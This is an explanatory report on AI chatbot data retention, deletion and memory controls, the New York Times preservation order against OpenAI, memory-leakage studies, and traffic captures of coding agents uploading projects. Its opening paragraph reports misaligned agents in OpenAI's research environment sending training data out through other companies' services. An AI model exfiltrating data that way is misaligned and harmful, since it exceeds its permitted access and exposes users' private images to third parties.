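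According to the Newsroom America report *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), agents in OpenAI's research environment sent out training and evaluation data while using other companies' services, before OpenAI introduced safeguards against this. The images came from users who had not opted out, so OpenAI was allowed to train on them.

The opt-out did not malfunction here. If anything, the leak is a reason to use it, because an image that never enters the training data can't leak from there. OpenAI said the data involved would not have included business data unless an administrator had chosen to share it. An opted-out user's images are still stored on OpenAI's servers and could leak in some other way.

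The leak also shows that training data can cause harm without a model learning from it. The agents had access to the images themselves and passed them on, whereas people who worry about training tend to imagine a future chatbot repeating their words. Steps to reduce personal information in the training data had not kept users' pictures out, and a person who agreed to "Improve the model for everyone" had little reason to expect that her picture could end up on an image-hosting site.

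Fifty-three is a small number for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but OpenAI said its investigation could take months, and the count may not be final. A user who read the news and opted out that evening would have kept her later pictures out of the training data, but OpenAI's terms did not promise to remove the pictures it already had.

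## Delete buttons, temporary chats and retention periods

A training opt-out does not remove old chats from a provider's servers. The user has to delete them, and deletion can take weeks. In 2025, a US court order interrupted deletion on most types of ChatGPT account for more than four months.

### After a user presses delete

Suppose the tenant deletes her ChatGPT conversation about the landlord's letter on November 1. The chat disappears from her list immediately, and neither she nor OpenAI's support staff can restore it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company then schedules the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, so a copy may exist until December 1. OpenAI doesn't explain the delay there, but large services usually keep data in several places, and removing every copy takes time.

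Deleted data may stay in a company's backups after it has been removed from the live systems. OpenAI tells business administrators that its backups may keep a deleted Library file for up to 30 additional days. It gives no separate backup period for chats.

ChatGPT saves Library files separately from the conversation. If the tenant uploaded the letter as a PDF, deleting the chat may leave the PDF in her Library, or in "Space" on some accounts, and she has to delete it there too. Files that someone uploads to a custom GPT as background knowledge stay until that person deletes the GPT. A file in a project stays until someone deletes the file or the project.

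Archiving a chat and disconnecting an app can also look like deletion, but neither deletes any chats. Archiving takes a chat out of the main list but leaves it in the account. Disconnecting an app, such as a calendar, stops ChatGPT from reading it, but OpenAI keeps earlier conversations that used the app's data until the user deletes them.

Deleting a chat doesn't remove copies that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account, but this exception may depend on the training setting. For Codex chats, OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app* limits the exception to users who allow training. The general help page doesn't include that condition. If it also applies to ordinary chats, someone who opts out of training before starting a chat can later delete it more completely.

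### Temporary chats and expiry dates

An ordinary chat on a personal ChatGPT account stays until the user deletes it, and the 30 days start then. A temporary chat expires automatically, but the provider usually keeps it for a while after the window closes. In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues found that this period ranged from one day to a month.

| Data | How long the provider may keep it |
|---|---|
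| Perplexity, incognito thread | 24 hours |
| Gemini, temporary chat | 72 hours |
| Claude, incognito chat | 30 days |
| ChatGPT, temporary chat | Up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT, chat the user has deleted | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Gemini API, prompts and outputs | 55 days |

A temporary chat in ChatGPT therefore has no shorter a retention limit than an ordinary chat that the user deletes as soon as she finishes. Temporary mode also keeps the chat out of training and memory, and she doesn't have to remember to delete it. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* adds that a personalized temporary chat can still draw on existing memories, so ChatGPT may have a good deal of information about her when the chat starts, even though the chat itself won't be saved to memory.

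Kochar and colleagues criticize these periods because they think a product should discard data once it has finished the user's task. The usual defense is safety. OpenAI says it may keep temporary chats for safety purposes, and a company that erased every conversation immediately could not review one after a report of abuse. That explains the delay, but the providers' pages don't make clear why Claude and ChatGPT need ten times as long as Gemini.

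Users can rarely choose how long a provider keeps their data. Kochar and colleagues found 788 settings and actions in 30 products. Of these, 73 were deletion controls, but only 21 had the sole effect of limiting retention.

### Exceptions to the usual periods

Providers also keep data to look for abuse. Google stores all Gemini API prompts and outputs for 55 days for this purpose. Providers can keep flagged conversations much longer. Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, if a conversation broke the usage policy, the company could keep it for up to two years and the safety scores from its filters for up to seven.

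Human review can have the same effect. In 2025 Google kept Gemini chats for up to three years if it had selected them for review. Users can't predict whether a reviewer will get their chat, whereas most can avoid breaking a usage policy. Either rule will affect few users, but the 55-day retention period applies to everyone who uses the Gemini API.

A court or a law can require a company to keep a record after the user presses delete. This duty has no standard length and may not end until years after the deletion.

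### Zero data retention

With zero data retention, OpenAI does not log prompts or answers and keeps no "application state", the stored material that lets a later request continue an earlier one, so there is nothing to delete later. On ordinary API accounts, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), and how long it keeps application state depends on which functions the customer uses.

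The tenant can't switch this on in her personal ChatGPT account, since only approved API customers can get it. With ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI does store conversations, and the organization's administrators decide for how long.

A person who uses another company's app may benefit from zero data retention without knowing it, but it limits only what OpenAI keeps. A legal research service could send a lawyer's question through a zero-retention connection and still save both the question and the answer on its own servers. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* (2025) advised businesses to check their own logs and backups for this reason.

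### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that the companies had copied its articles to train AI models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced those articles for users. Other publishers brought similar suits. Lawyers on both sides agreed that there were too many ChatGPT conversation logs to read in full, so they would have to work from a sample.

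In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI stop deleting logs altogether. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, refused, but she asked whether OpenAI could set deleted chats aside or anonymize them. By May she still had no clear answer, and the publishers had written again to say that the number of deleted chats was large. On May 13, Wang's *Order* (2025) required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". This applied from then on, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

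The order was only two pages long and named no exempt accounts. At a hearing on May 27, Wang clarified that it did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI's notice to users, which it published on June 5, set out who was affected:

| Account | Usual rule in 2025 | Under the order |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Deleted chats gone within 30 days | OpenAI kept them |
| ChatGPT Team (now Business) | Deleted chats gone within 30 days | OpenAI kept them |
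| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Administrators set the period; deleted chats gone within 30 days | Exempt |
| API | Logs gone after 30 days | OpenAI kept them |
| API with zero data retention | Nothing stored | Nothing to keep |

The order also covered temporary chats on the affected plans. OpenAI said it held the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access, and that it could use the data only to meet legal obligations. The order did not change anyone's training setting.

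OpenAI had been keeping the chats for about three weeks by the time of the notice. One user's complaint on X that "my deleted chatgpt chats are actually not deleted" drew more than a million views, VentureBeat reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by calling for an "AI privilege" comparable to the confidentiality of a conversation with a lawyer or doctor, but no such privilege protected the chats at the time.

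### Why the publishers wanted them

The publishers argued that some people use ChatGPT to read articles without paying, and that those people are more likely than others to delete their chats. If so, the remaining chats would make copying look rarer than it is.

Suppose, for illustration, that one chat in 1,000 contains a copied article. If users delete half of those chats but only a tenth of all the others, about one in 1,800 of the remaining chats contains a copied article. A random sample of the remaining chats, however large, would therefore underestimate the original rate by nearly half.

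At the January hearing, Wang described a user who might get around the paywall, hear about the lawsuit and ask OpenAI to delete everything. When OpenAI asked her to reconsider the order, Wang (2025) refused on May 16, partly because the company had not addressed this possibility. She invited both sides to propose a way to find out whether the deleted chats differed from the rest.

OpenAI took its objections to the district judge, Sidney Stein, on June 3 (OpenAI, 2025). It argued that the publishers had no evidence that anyone was deleting chats to hide copying, and that it already kept tens of billions of conversations the publishers could sample. It said the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted kept was irrelevant to their claims. OpenAI also said that full compliance would take months of engineering work, and that people tell ChatGPT about their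 health, money and relationships on the understanding that they can delete what they write.

OpenAI's complaint about timing was also fairly strong. It had told the Times's lawyers about its deletion practices in February 2024, and it says they raised no objection for ten months. The publishers reply that they had asked for evidence about ChatGPT's outputs that month, so OpenAI should have started preserving it then.

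OpenAI's argument against the court order was strongest for the API. API customers can't pick out individual logs for early deletion, because OpenAI removes them all on the same schedule, so a guilty user can't delete the evidence early. The order still covered the API. In *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, Willison expected the company to lose some paying API customers to rivals whose retention promises were not subject to the order.

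Stein rejected the objections on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. This inference was not a finding that users had done so. A plausible suspicion was enough because the court was deciding whether to keep possible evidence until somebody could check it.

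### What stayed after September 26

OpenAI and the publishers later agreed to end the duty to save new data, and Wang approved this on October 9, 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty as of September 26. From that date, OpenAI could resume deleting most chats on its usual schedule.

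However, OpenAI agreed to go on preserving the chats it had already set aside, except those from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep saving new logs, regardless of the user's location, from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had listed. Most of these domains appear to be news sites. The agreement gives no date on which OpenAI may erase the older chats.

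In its October 2025 update for users, OpenAI said it still held "limited historical April–September 2025 user data". The range probably starts in April because a chat that someone deleted late that month could still have been on OpenAI's systems, inside its 30-day window, when the order began on May 13.

### The 20 million chats

In the best-known part of the dispute, the publishers first asked for 1.4 billion chats, according to OpenAI, and the number later came down to 20 million. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes these as a random sample of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. The law firm Anderson Kill says the sample left out deleted and temporary chats. Handing it over therefore did not give the publishers the chats that OpenAI had saved under the May 2025 order.

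OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that might involve the publishers' work. In a November 24, 2025 filing, OpenAI (2025) estimated that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 chats. If it had to hand over the whole sample, strangers would read nearly everyone else's conversations for a lawsuit that had nothing to do with them.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld her decision on January 5, 2026. The judges reasoned that chats without any copied news could still matter because they bear on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without a license. If people mostly ask ChatGPT for recipes and computer code, OpenAI might cite that as evidence that the product doesn't replace a newspaper. Stein also noted that OpenAI had cited no case law requiring the court to choose the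 method that burdens users' privacy least, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*.

Wang found the privacy risk acceptable, the National Law Review reported, because the sample was small compared with tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order limited what the lawyers could do with it. Even after de-identification, a detailed account of a family quarrel may identify the family. But the publishers' outside lawyers and consultants had little reason to look for that family, and the protective order barred them from publishing what they read.

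OpenAI complied, and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says it removed or masked personal information and set up access controls to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant data. It also objects that both Wang and the Times had relied on Anthropic's willingness to hand over five million user conversations in another case, so chats from Anthropic's users have become evidence too.

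In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). On July 9 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, replaced millions of the logs they had requested for the sample, and removed so much text from the rest that it became "unusable". They also allege that deletions continued after the May 2025 order.

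The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that ChatGPT systematically reproduced their work. OpenAI responded in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). In 2025, OpenAI had submitted a sworn statement that it never deleted data in response to the litigation. OpenAI's chronology of the case, which runs to the end of October 2026, lists no ruling on the sanctions motion.

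### A chat deleted on June 1, 2025

Suppose a woman in Ohio with a ChatGPT Plus account writes about a medical test and deletes the conversation on June 1, 2025. It disappears from her screen immediately. Normally OpenAI would have erased it by July 1, but the order is already in force, so OpenAI keeps a copy in the separate system. It gives her no notice of this until June 5, and by then she can't do anything about it.

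The duty ended on September 26, but that doesn't help her either, because OpenAI had already saved her chat and has agreed to keep what it saved. The publishers' lawyers won't find it among the 20 million chats, since it's too recent and she deleted it. If she had been in Dublin, OpenAI could have erased the copy after the October agreement.

On the same day, a clinic in Ohio sends the same question through an app that uses OpenAI's API with zero data retention. OpenAI processes the question, returns the answer and stores neither, so it has no copy for the order to cover. If the app has a history with a delete button, the button deletes only the app maker's copy. How long the maker otherwise keeps the question depends on its own retention period.

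The two accounts differ mainly in whether a record already existed when the order arrived. The woman in Ohio depended on later deletion, which a court could stop, while the clinic depended on OpenAI never making a record. The order did not require OpenAI to start making one.

### Was "deleted" false?

The argument that OpenAI's promise was false is strongest for the 23 days between the order and the notice. Someone who opened a temporary chat on May 20 to write about an affair was relying on a promise that OpenAI knew it could not keep for the time being. The company was already working on compliance by May 15, when it asked Wang to reconsider, and could have added a warning beside the delete button that week. In the main text of its June 3 filing, OpenAI still said that it purges deleted chats within 30 days, and it mentioned in a footnote that it was now preserving them. OpenAI may have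 hoped that Wang would withdraw the order quickly, but users had to decide what to type in the meantime.

The milder criticism, that the word "delete" is incomplete, would hold even if there had never been a lawsuit. Deleting a ChatGPT chat normally removes it from view immediately and from OpenAI's systems within a month, with exceptions, but a file from the chat may stay in the Library. A button has room for only a word or two, so it's reasonable to explain backups on a help page. It seems less reasonable to leave users to discover the Library file themselves, since ChatGPT could ask whether to delete it too.

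OpenAI's defenders can say that the company made its promise honestly and a court order later prevented it from keeping it. OpenAI had always reserved the right to keep data for legal reasons, and Stein cited that part of the user agreement in rejecting the company's objections, according to Ars Technica's *NYT To Start Searching Deleted ChatGPT Logs After Beating OpenAI In Court*. No company can promise its users that it will disobey a court, and OpenAI fought the order from the first week.

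This last reading best explains why the chats survived. The delete button did not malfunction; a disclosed exception applied. But users could learn from the terms only that a court might one day intervene. On May 13 a court did, for nearly every consumer account, and OpenAI's legal position gave it no reason to wait three weeks before saying so. If the publishers are right that some deletions continued after the order, OpenAI also erased some users' chats, as they had asked, when it was supposed to be keeping them.

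## Memory switches and what remains after deletion

ChatGPT may keep using a fact from a deleted chat even after OpenAI erases the chat, because the product can also store the fact in its memory. Most large chatbots now have a similar memory feature. Users who want to remove a fact often have to delete it in at least two places, and turning memory off may not delete anything.

### How chatbots remember

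Saved memory is a set of short notes. When a user mentions something that could matter later, the model calls an internal tool, which appears as "bio" in ChatGPT data exports, to write an entry such as "User is vegetarian". The product can then add that entry to the text the model receives in later chats. Saving an entry doesn't train the model, because its parameters don't change.

Chat-history recall draws on the old conversations themselves. On paid plans, Claude can search them when a user asks what they discussed before, and the search appears as a step in the chat. ChatGPT goes through past chats in the background, a process that OpenAI introduced in April 2025 and calls dreaming. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the process combines details from many chats and revises them over time, so a planned trip to Singapore is later remembered as one the user has taken.

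In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a stronger version, in which a continually updated summary replaces the list of notes. Some users can switch back to the list. That August, Anthropic made nearly the opposite change. Claude used to summarize conversations after they ended but now saves separate topics during the chat, as Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains.

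Gemini, too, can use both facts a user saves and past chats, which Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* treats as separate features. Eligible subscribers can also connect Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Google's search services, which gives Gemini a third place to find the same fact.

### Deleting a chat, deleting a memory, turning memory off

Suppose ChatGPT saved a note from the tenant's chat about her landlord's letter, saying that she might have to move. Deleting the chat doesn't delete the note. If she deletes only the note, ChatGPT may pick up the same fact again from the chat through recall. If she turns memory off, the chat remains, and ChatGPT can make new memories from it after she turns memory back on.

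To remove the fact, she has to delete both the note and the chat. OpenAI also tells users to check the memory summary, archived chats, Library files and connected apps.

The table compares the consumer versions of four products.

| Product | Delete a chat | Delete a memory | Turn memory off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved memories from the chat stay | The chat stays, and recall may still use it | Chats stay; what happens to memories depends on the switch |
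| Claude | Memory entries from the chat stay | The chat stays, and paying users can still search it | "Pause" keeps the memories, "Reset" erases them |
| Gemini | The chat also leaves Gemini Apps Activity | A fact from a connected app goes only if the user deletes every chat containing it and disconnects the app | Possible for a single chat, which Gemini can still use to personalize others |
| Copilot | Users delete memories separately | Users delete chats separately | Saved memories stay |

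ChatGPT has several controls that users could mistake for a memory off switch. "Delete and turn off memory" erases what the summary shows. Turning off "Reference chat history" leaves the saved notes in place, though within 30 days OpenAI deletes what it derived from old chats. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring up a subject less often, which may be what a person wants after a death in the family, but it does not delete the source of the information.

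Gemini's switch for a single chat is the easiest to misread. Turning off Personal Intelligence, Google's name for this personalization, stops Gemini from using a person's past in that chat, but Gemini can still use the chat later. A user who turns it off before asking about a rash might wrongly assume that the question will stay out of other chats. Google advises a temporary chat for people who don't want the activity saved.

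In August 2026, two companies changed what their controls delete. In Claude's older memory, deleting a conversation also removed its content from the summary within 24 hours. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that in the new version, related entries stay until the user deletes them. In the older Copilot app, turning off personalization made Copilot "forget its memories of your conversations", in Microsoft's words. In the app available since August 18, turning off saved memories does not delete them, but users can delete them with a separate "Delete all memories" button.

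Both companies document the new behavior, so neither change is a malfunction. But a habit that worked in July may now leave a memory behind, and people who still follow it may not think to reread the help page.

In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for work, switching off personalization from chat history deletes the inferences Copilot has drawn from past chats. Microsoft warns that Copilot restores them if the user switches the setting back on within 30 days.

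### Who starts a memory

ChatGPT writes most saved memories without an explicit request. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues studied 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had donated copies of their ChatGPT data. The researchers searched the user message before each of the 2,050 memory entries in the data for words such as "remember", "save" or "note that". They found a request before only 84 entries, or 4%, and attributed the other 96% to ChatGPT.

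Zaman and Hoque (2026) reached almost the same figure in a larger study, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*. They examined ChatGPT histories collected in February 2026 from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and classed more than 95% of memory updates as automatic. Their search allowed for misspellings and included phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu.

Both teams searched for set phrases, so both would miss some requests. For example, a user who writes "from now on, assume I can't eat nuts" has asked for something lasting but might not have used any of the listed words. Because the studies share this weakness, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, in the data Dash and colleagues used, missed requests would have to be about eleven times as common as detected ones for users to have started half of the entries.

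The 96% figure does not measure how many memories users objected to. OpenAI discloses that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, and a vegetarian may be glad not to have to repeat her dietary preference.

Storing sensitive facts is harder to justify. OpenAI's documentation said the company had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. Yet Dash and colleagues found data in the EU's specially protected categories, mostly about health, in 7% of the entries, or roughly 140. Even if all 84 requested entries were sensitive, about 60 sensitive entries would remain that no user appears to have requested.

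The exact number is uncertain because an AI model did the labeling, and in a check of 100 entries it agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time on average. The finding suggests that OpenAI often missed its own training goal, but it doesn't prove a malfunction, because a training goal isn't a guarantee.

Most of the notes were accurate. The same AI model rated 77% of them as direct statements or paraphrases of what users had written, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some notes may have received low ratings because they came from uploaded files that the rating model didn't have. In other cases, ChatGPT had inferred slightly more than the user said. For example, when one person asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana, which the rating model marked as weakly supported.

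An unsupported inference about health could do more harm. Zaman and Hoque warn that ChatGPT's memory can record a passing symptom as a lasting diagnosis. A user would not find that mistake by rereading her chats, because it exists only in the memory entry.

### Questioning five products from outside

Outsiders can't inspect a company's servers, but they can test deletion by giving a product made-up facts, deleting them, and asking for them again. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) did this with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika, in about 3,800 sessions on free accounts in June and July 2026.

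The researchers first invented two people and gave each of them 83 attributes, ranging from diet and job to medical conditions and criminal records. The values served as canaries, details that a product would be unlikely to produce unless someone had supplied them. Some canaries combined ordinary facts in uncommon ways, such as a young adult with a rare chronic illness.

An automated browser then gave the products these facts over several chats. In one version, the invented person mentioned the facts while asking for ordinary help, such as with an email, and never asked the product to remember anything. In the other, the person pasted text containing phrases that a product could mistake for a request to remember.

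The researchers tested three states:

1. Chats and memories both kept.
2. Chats deleted, memories kept.
3. Chats and memories both deleted, followed by a wait of 48 hours.

In each state, the researchers checked the product's memory list, if it had one. They asked a general question, such as "What do you remember about me?", and a targeted question about each attribute. They also made indirect requests, sometimes setting a task that required the fact or claiming that the matter was urgent.

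The main measure is the leakage rate, the share of evaluated answers that disclose the planted fact. An AI model scored the answers, and its scores matched human labels on 99% of a 500-answer sample.

The leakage rate differs from the share of facts a product has stored. Jarin and colleagues counted a fact as stored if it appeared in the memory list or if at least one direct question brought it out. When the ordinary chats were deleted and the memories kept, ChatGPT had stored 67 of the 83 attributes (80.7%), but its leakage rate for targeted questions was only 35.0%. A user who asks once and gets "I don't know" therefore can't conclude that the fact is gone.

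The pasted text increased storage in every product except Replika, most in Copilot, where the stored share rose from 39.8% to 65.1%. People often paste emails and documents into chatbots, so a phrase written for somebody else could create a memory.

### What the memory list leaves out

The next table shows the share of the 83 attributes that each method revealed after the ordinary chats were deleted and the memories kept. The last column combines the results for the visible list with the gaps the researchers reported.

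| Product | Visible list | General question | Targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |

On average, the visible lists showed 20.7% of the attributes, while targeted questions revealed 41.9%. Jarin and colleagues describe this difference of 21.2 percentage points as about 20% less information, but in relative terms, users could see only about half of what the products could tell them.

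Claude's list revealed 21 attributes, as many as the targeted questions did, but it was still missing at least five. The list and both kinds of question together revealed 26.

A complete list is a better way to check what a product remembers than asking it. Microsoft told users of the older Copilot app to check any change by asking "What do you know about me?" In the tests, Copilot revealed 15 attributes when asked the general question and 29 when asked targeted ones. A user who followed Microsoft's advice could have concluded that a fact was gone when a more specific question would still have retrieved it.

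Jarin and colleagues attribute the gap to internal memory that users can't see. But OpenAI can take up to 30 days to erase what it has derived from past chats, so some of ChatGPT's answers may have come from information awaiting deletion. Users can't see the information in either case, though a disclosed delay is a smaller fault than permanently keeping information that no setting affects.

Remembered facts can also leave the product. In a separate test with all memory on, the researchers had Gemini send emails, which the other products did not do on their own. Gemini included planted facts that nobody had mentioned in the current chat, with a leakage rate of 31.9%. Across all attempts, it disclosed 59 of the 83 attributes at least once, including a home address and a miscarriage. The prompts were designed to provoke this, so the rate is a poor guide to leakage in ordinary emails, but the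 test shows that memory can affect the sharing stage.

### After everything was deleted

Deleting memories reduced leakage in all five products but did not end it. The table gives leakage rates for targeted questions before and after the researchers deleted the memories. It also gives the mean after deletion, which includes indirect requests as well. The chats were already gone when the "before" rates were measured. The two "before" figures for Replika were calculated from the averages for all five products.

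| Product | Ordinary chats, before | Ordinary chats, after | Pasted text, before | Pasted text, after | Mean after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 2.1% |

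Some of the surviving facts were very personal. ChatGPT still disclosed a case of ulcerative colitis, an estrangement from parents and an approved US work visa. Replika disclosed mental-health problems and self-harm.

The order of the products in the last column depends partly on how the question types are weighted. Jarin and colleagues gave targeted questions half the weight and the three types of indirect request the other half. If all four types counted equally, Replika would come first with a mean of about 15%, ahead of ChatGPT at about 13%. Claude and Gemini would still have the lowest rates.

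Copilot's results are the strangest. Deleting its memories made almost no difference after the ordinary chats but removed nearly everything after the pasted text. If the delete button simply didn't work, it should have failed both times. The deletion may have gone wrong on particular accounts, or Copilot may have needed longer to process it.

The researchers also could not delete data the same way in every product. Gemini's option to delete all memories was unavailable, so they deleted only its chats and activity. For ChatGPT, they deleted all chats and saved memories, but they do not mention deleting the newer memory summary or say whether their accounts had it. OpenAI was rolling out that summary during the tests. If the accounts had it, some facts could have survived there. Jarin and colleagues do not describe how they deleted data from Replika, which makes its 15.4% hard to interpret.

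### Could the products have guessed?

A correct answer after deletion is evidence of memory only if the product was unlikely to guess it. Researchers can measure guessing by asking the same questions from new accounts that have been given no information, but Jarin and colleagues don't report doing this.

They relied on the unusual values instead, which works better for some facts than for others. A model is very unlikely to name ulcerative colitis by chance, but relationship status has only a few common values. After the pasted-text chats, ChatGPT mainly disclosed relationship status, sexual orientation, alcohol use and household details, and some of those answers could be guesses.

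Guessing probably doesn't explain most of ChatGPT's result, however. Some of the indirect requests demanded an immediate answer, which should encourage guessing, yet after the ordinary chats they produced a rate of only 6.4%, compared with 26.7% for the targeted questions. Gemini's 0.0% on the same targeted questions also suggests that the answers were not easy to guess, though products may differ in how readily they guess.

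The missing comparison with an untrained account matters more for Claude and Gemini than for ChatGPT. If an untrained Claude account had guessed 2% of the answers, Claude's mean of 2.1% would not be evidence of leakage. The finding that all five products leaked after deletion is therefore weaker than the finding about ChatGPT.

### Whether 48 hours was long enough

OpenAI may keep both deleted chats and logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, so a test two days after deletion can't show that it kept either one longer than promised.

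Keeping a copy of a deleted memory on a server is different from using it in an answer. OpenAI says deleting a saved memory stops ChatGPT from using it for future personalization, although the change can take time to spread through its systems. Someone who deletes a saved memory of a diagnosis on Monday would reasonably expect ChatGPT not to mention it on Wednesday, even if a log still exists.

Waiting two days was a fairer test for Claude, because Anthropic said that its older memory would reflect a deleted chat within 24 hours. Google warns that Gemini may take days to reflect a deletion, but that warning is about emails and photos deleted from connected apps, and the researchers deleted chats. Repeating the questions after 31 days would have separated slow deletion from failed deletion. If ChatGPT had still named the diagnosis then, it would have been a much more serious problem for OpenAI.

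The test results for Claude and Copilot come from versions that Anthropic and Microsoft replaced in August. In the tests, Claude stored all the planted financial attributes. Anthropic now says that Claude never saves financial account numbers and that, by default, it does not save information about health, religion or politics. Until someone repeats the test, we won't know whether the old rates apply to the new versions or whether the new rules work as Anthropic describes.

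### What two invented people can support

The thousands of answers came from only two sets of facts on a small number of accounts. If deletion failed on one account, it could affect the answers about all 83 attributes at once. Copilot's results show how much can change from one set of chats to the next. Testing twenty accounts with ten facts each would give a better estimate of how often deletion fails than testing two invented people with 83.

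Testing with two invented people can show that a failure is possible. If ChatGPT names a rare illness two days after the user deleted every chat and saved memory, some copy survived the steps an ordinary user would take. But two people are too few to estimate how many ChatGPT users would have the same experience, or to rank ChatGPT against Replika. The researchers call for tests with more invented people and with paid accounts.

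Jarin and colleagues report no responses from the five companies, which could check their own records for the test accounts. OpenAI, for instance, could determine whether the diagnosis came from a memory summary that the researchers had not deleted, a deletion still in progress, or a fault. In the first case, a better delete button would solve the problem because users would no longer have to know all the places to look.

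## Privacy settings in coding agents: what traffic captures found

Outsiders can check a coding agent more directly than a chatbot's memory, because part of the agent runs on the developer's computer and sends data through that computer's network connection. In 2026, independent developers captured the traffic from two agents, Grok Build and ZCode. Both agents packaged whole projects, including their history, and sent at least some of them to the company's cloud storage. The privacy switches in the agents' menus did not stop this.

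### How a traffic capture works

Programs encrypt what they send, so someone who simply records the traffic sees little more than destinations and sizes. A traffic capture gets around this with a proxy, a program that relays data between the agent and the internet. cereblab used a free one called mitmproxy to test Grok Build. The method has five steps:

1. Run the proxy on the test computer and make the agent connect through it.
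2. Tell the computer to trust the proxy's certificate, the digital proof of identity that a server normally presents. The agent then encrypts its data for the proxy, which decrypts it, records it and passes it on. This fails if an agent accepts only its maker's certificate, but Grok Build had no such check.
3. Plant canaries. cereblab put a different invented marker in each file, including fake passwords in a .env file, so that a marker in the traffic would point to one file.
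4. Do a control run, telling the agent not to open any files.
5. Compare the channels, meaning the different server addresses the agent sends to. The proxy records how much data went to each and how the server replied. The reply code 200 means that the server accepted the request.

A capture shows what left the computer, but not whether the company later read it, trained on it or deleted it.

### Why some code has to leave

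A hosted model can't work on code it hasn't received. If a developer asks why a login page crashes, the agent may open three files, run a test, and send the files and the test output to the model. jmlopezdona lists other inputs that developers may overlook, such as error messages, web pages and rows from a connected database. If the agent runs a command that prints a password, the password goes to the model too.

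Some agents also index a project to search it quickly. Cursor, an AI code editor, does this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a piece of code is about. Gergely writes in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* that Cursor creates the embeddings on the user's computer and sends only those. Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?*, which is based on the companies' documentation, says that Cursor uploads the code in chunks, computes the embeddings and then discards the plain text. In both accounts, Cursor's servers keep no readable copy, but the accounts disagree about whether the code leaves the computer.

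Code is therefore expected in an agent's traffic. A capture can show whether the agent sends more than the task needs.

### Two channels in Grok Build

cereblab tested version 0.2.93 of Grok Build on a Mac in July 2026 and found two channels that carried code.

The model channel carried the conversation, including any file the agent opened. When Grok Build read the .env file, it sent the fake passwords in it unredacted. It also put the passwords in an archive that it sent through a second channel for storage.

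In the control run, cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" without reading any files, and the marker from an unopened file did not appear in the model channel. Someone who checked only that channel would have concluded that unopened files stayed on the computer.

In a session with a 12 GB repository of random files that the agent never opened, the storage channel carried 5.10 GiB, about 27,800 times the 192 KB carried by the model channel. Most of it went out in 73 chunks of about 75 MB, and xAI's server accepted every one. cereblab stopped recording while the upload was still running, so the test doesn't show whether all 12 GB would have been uploaded.

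The server also kept accepting pieces of the repository after the free account reached its model usage limit. The agent was no longer getting answers by then, so the upload did not depend on the model running.

These volumes made it very likely that unopened files were leaving the computer, but didn't show what the upload contained. To find out, cereblab ran another test on a real project, this time with "Improve the model" turned off. The prompt again told the agent to reply "OK" and open nothing. Grok Build uploaded a Git bundle, a single file from which the version-control program Git can rebuild a project and its history. cereblab rebuilt the project from the captured bundle and found the unopened file inside, with its marker intact. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

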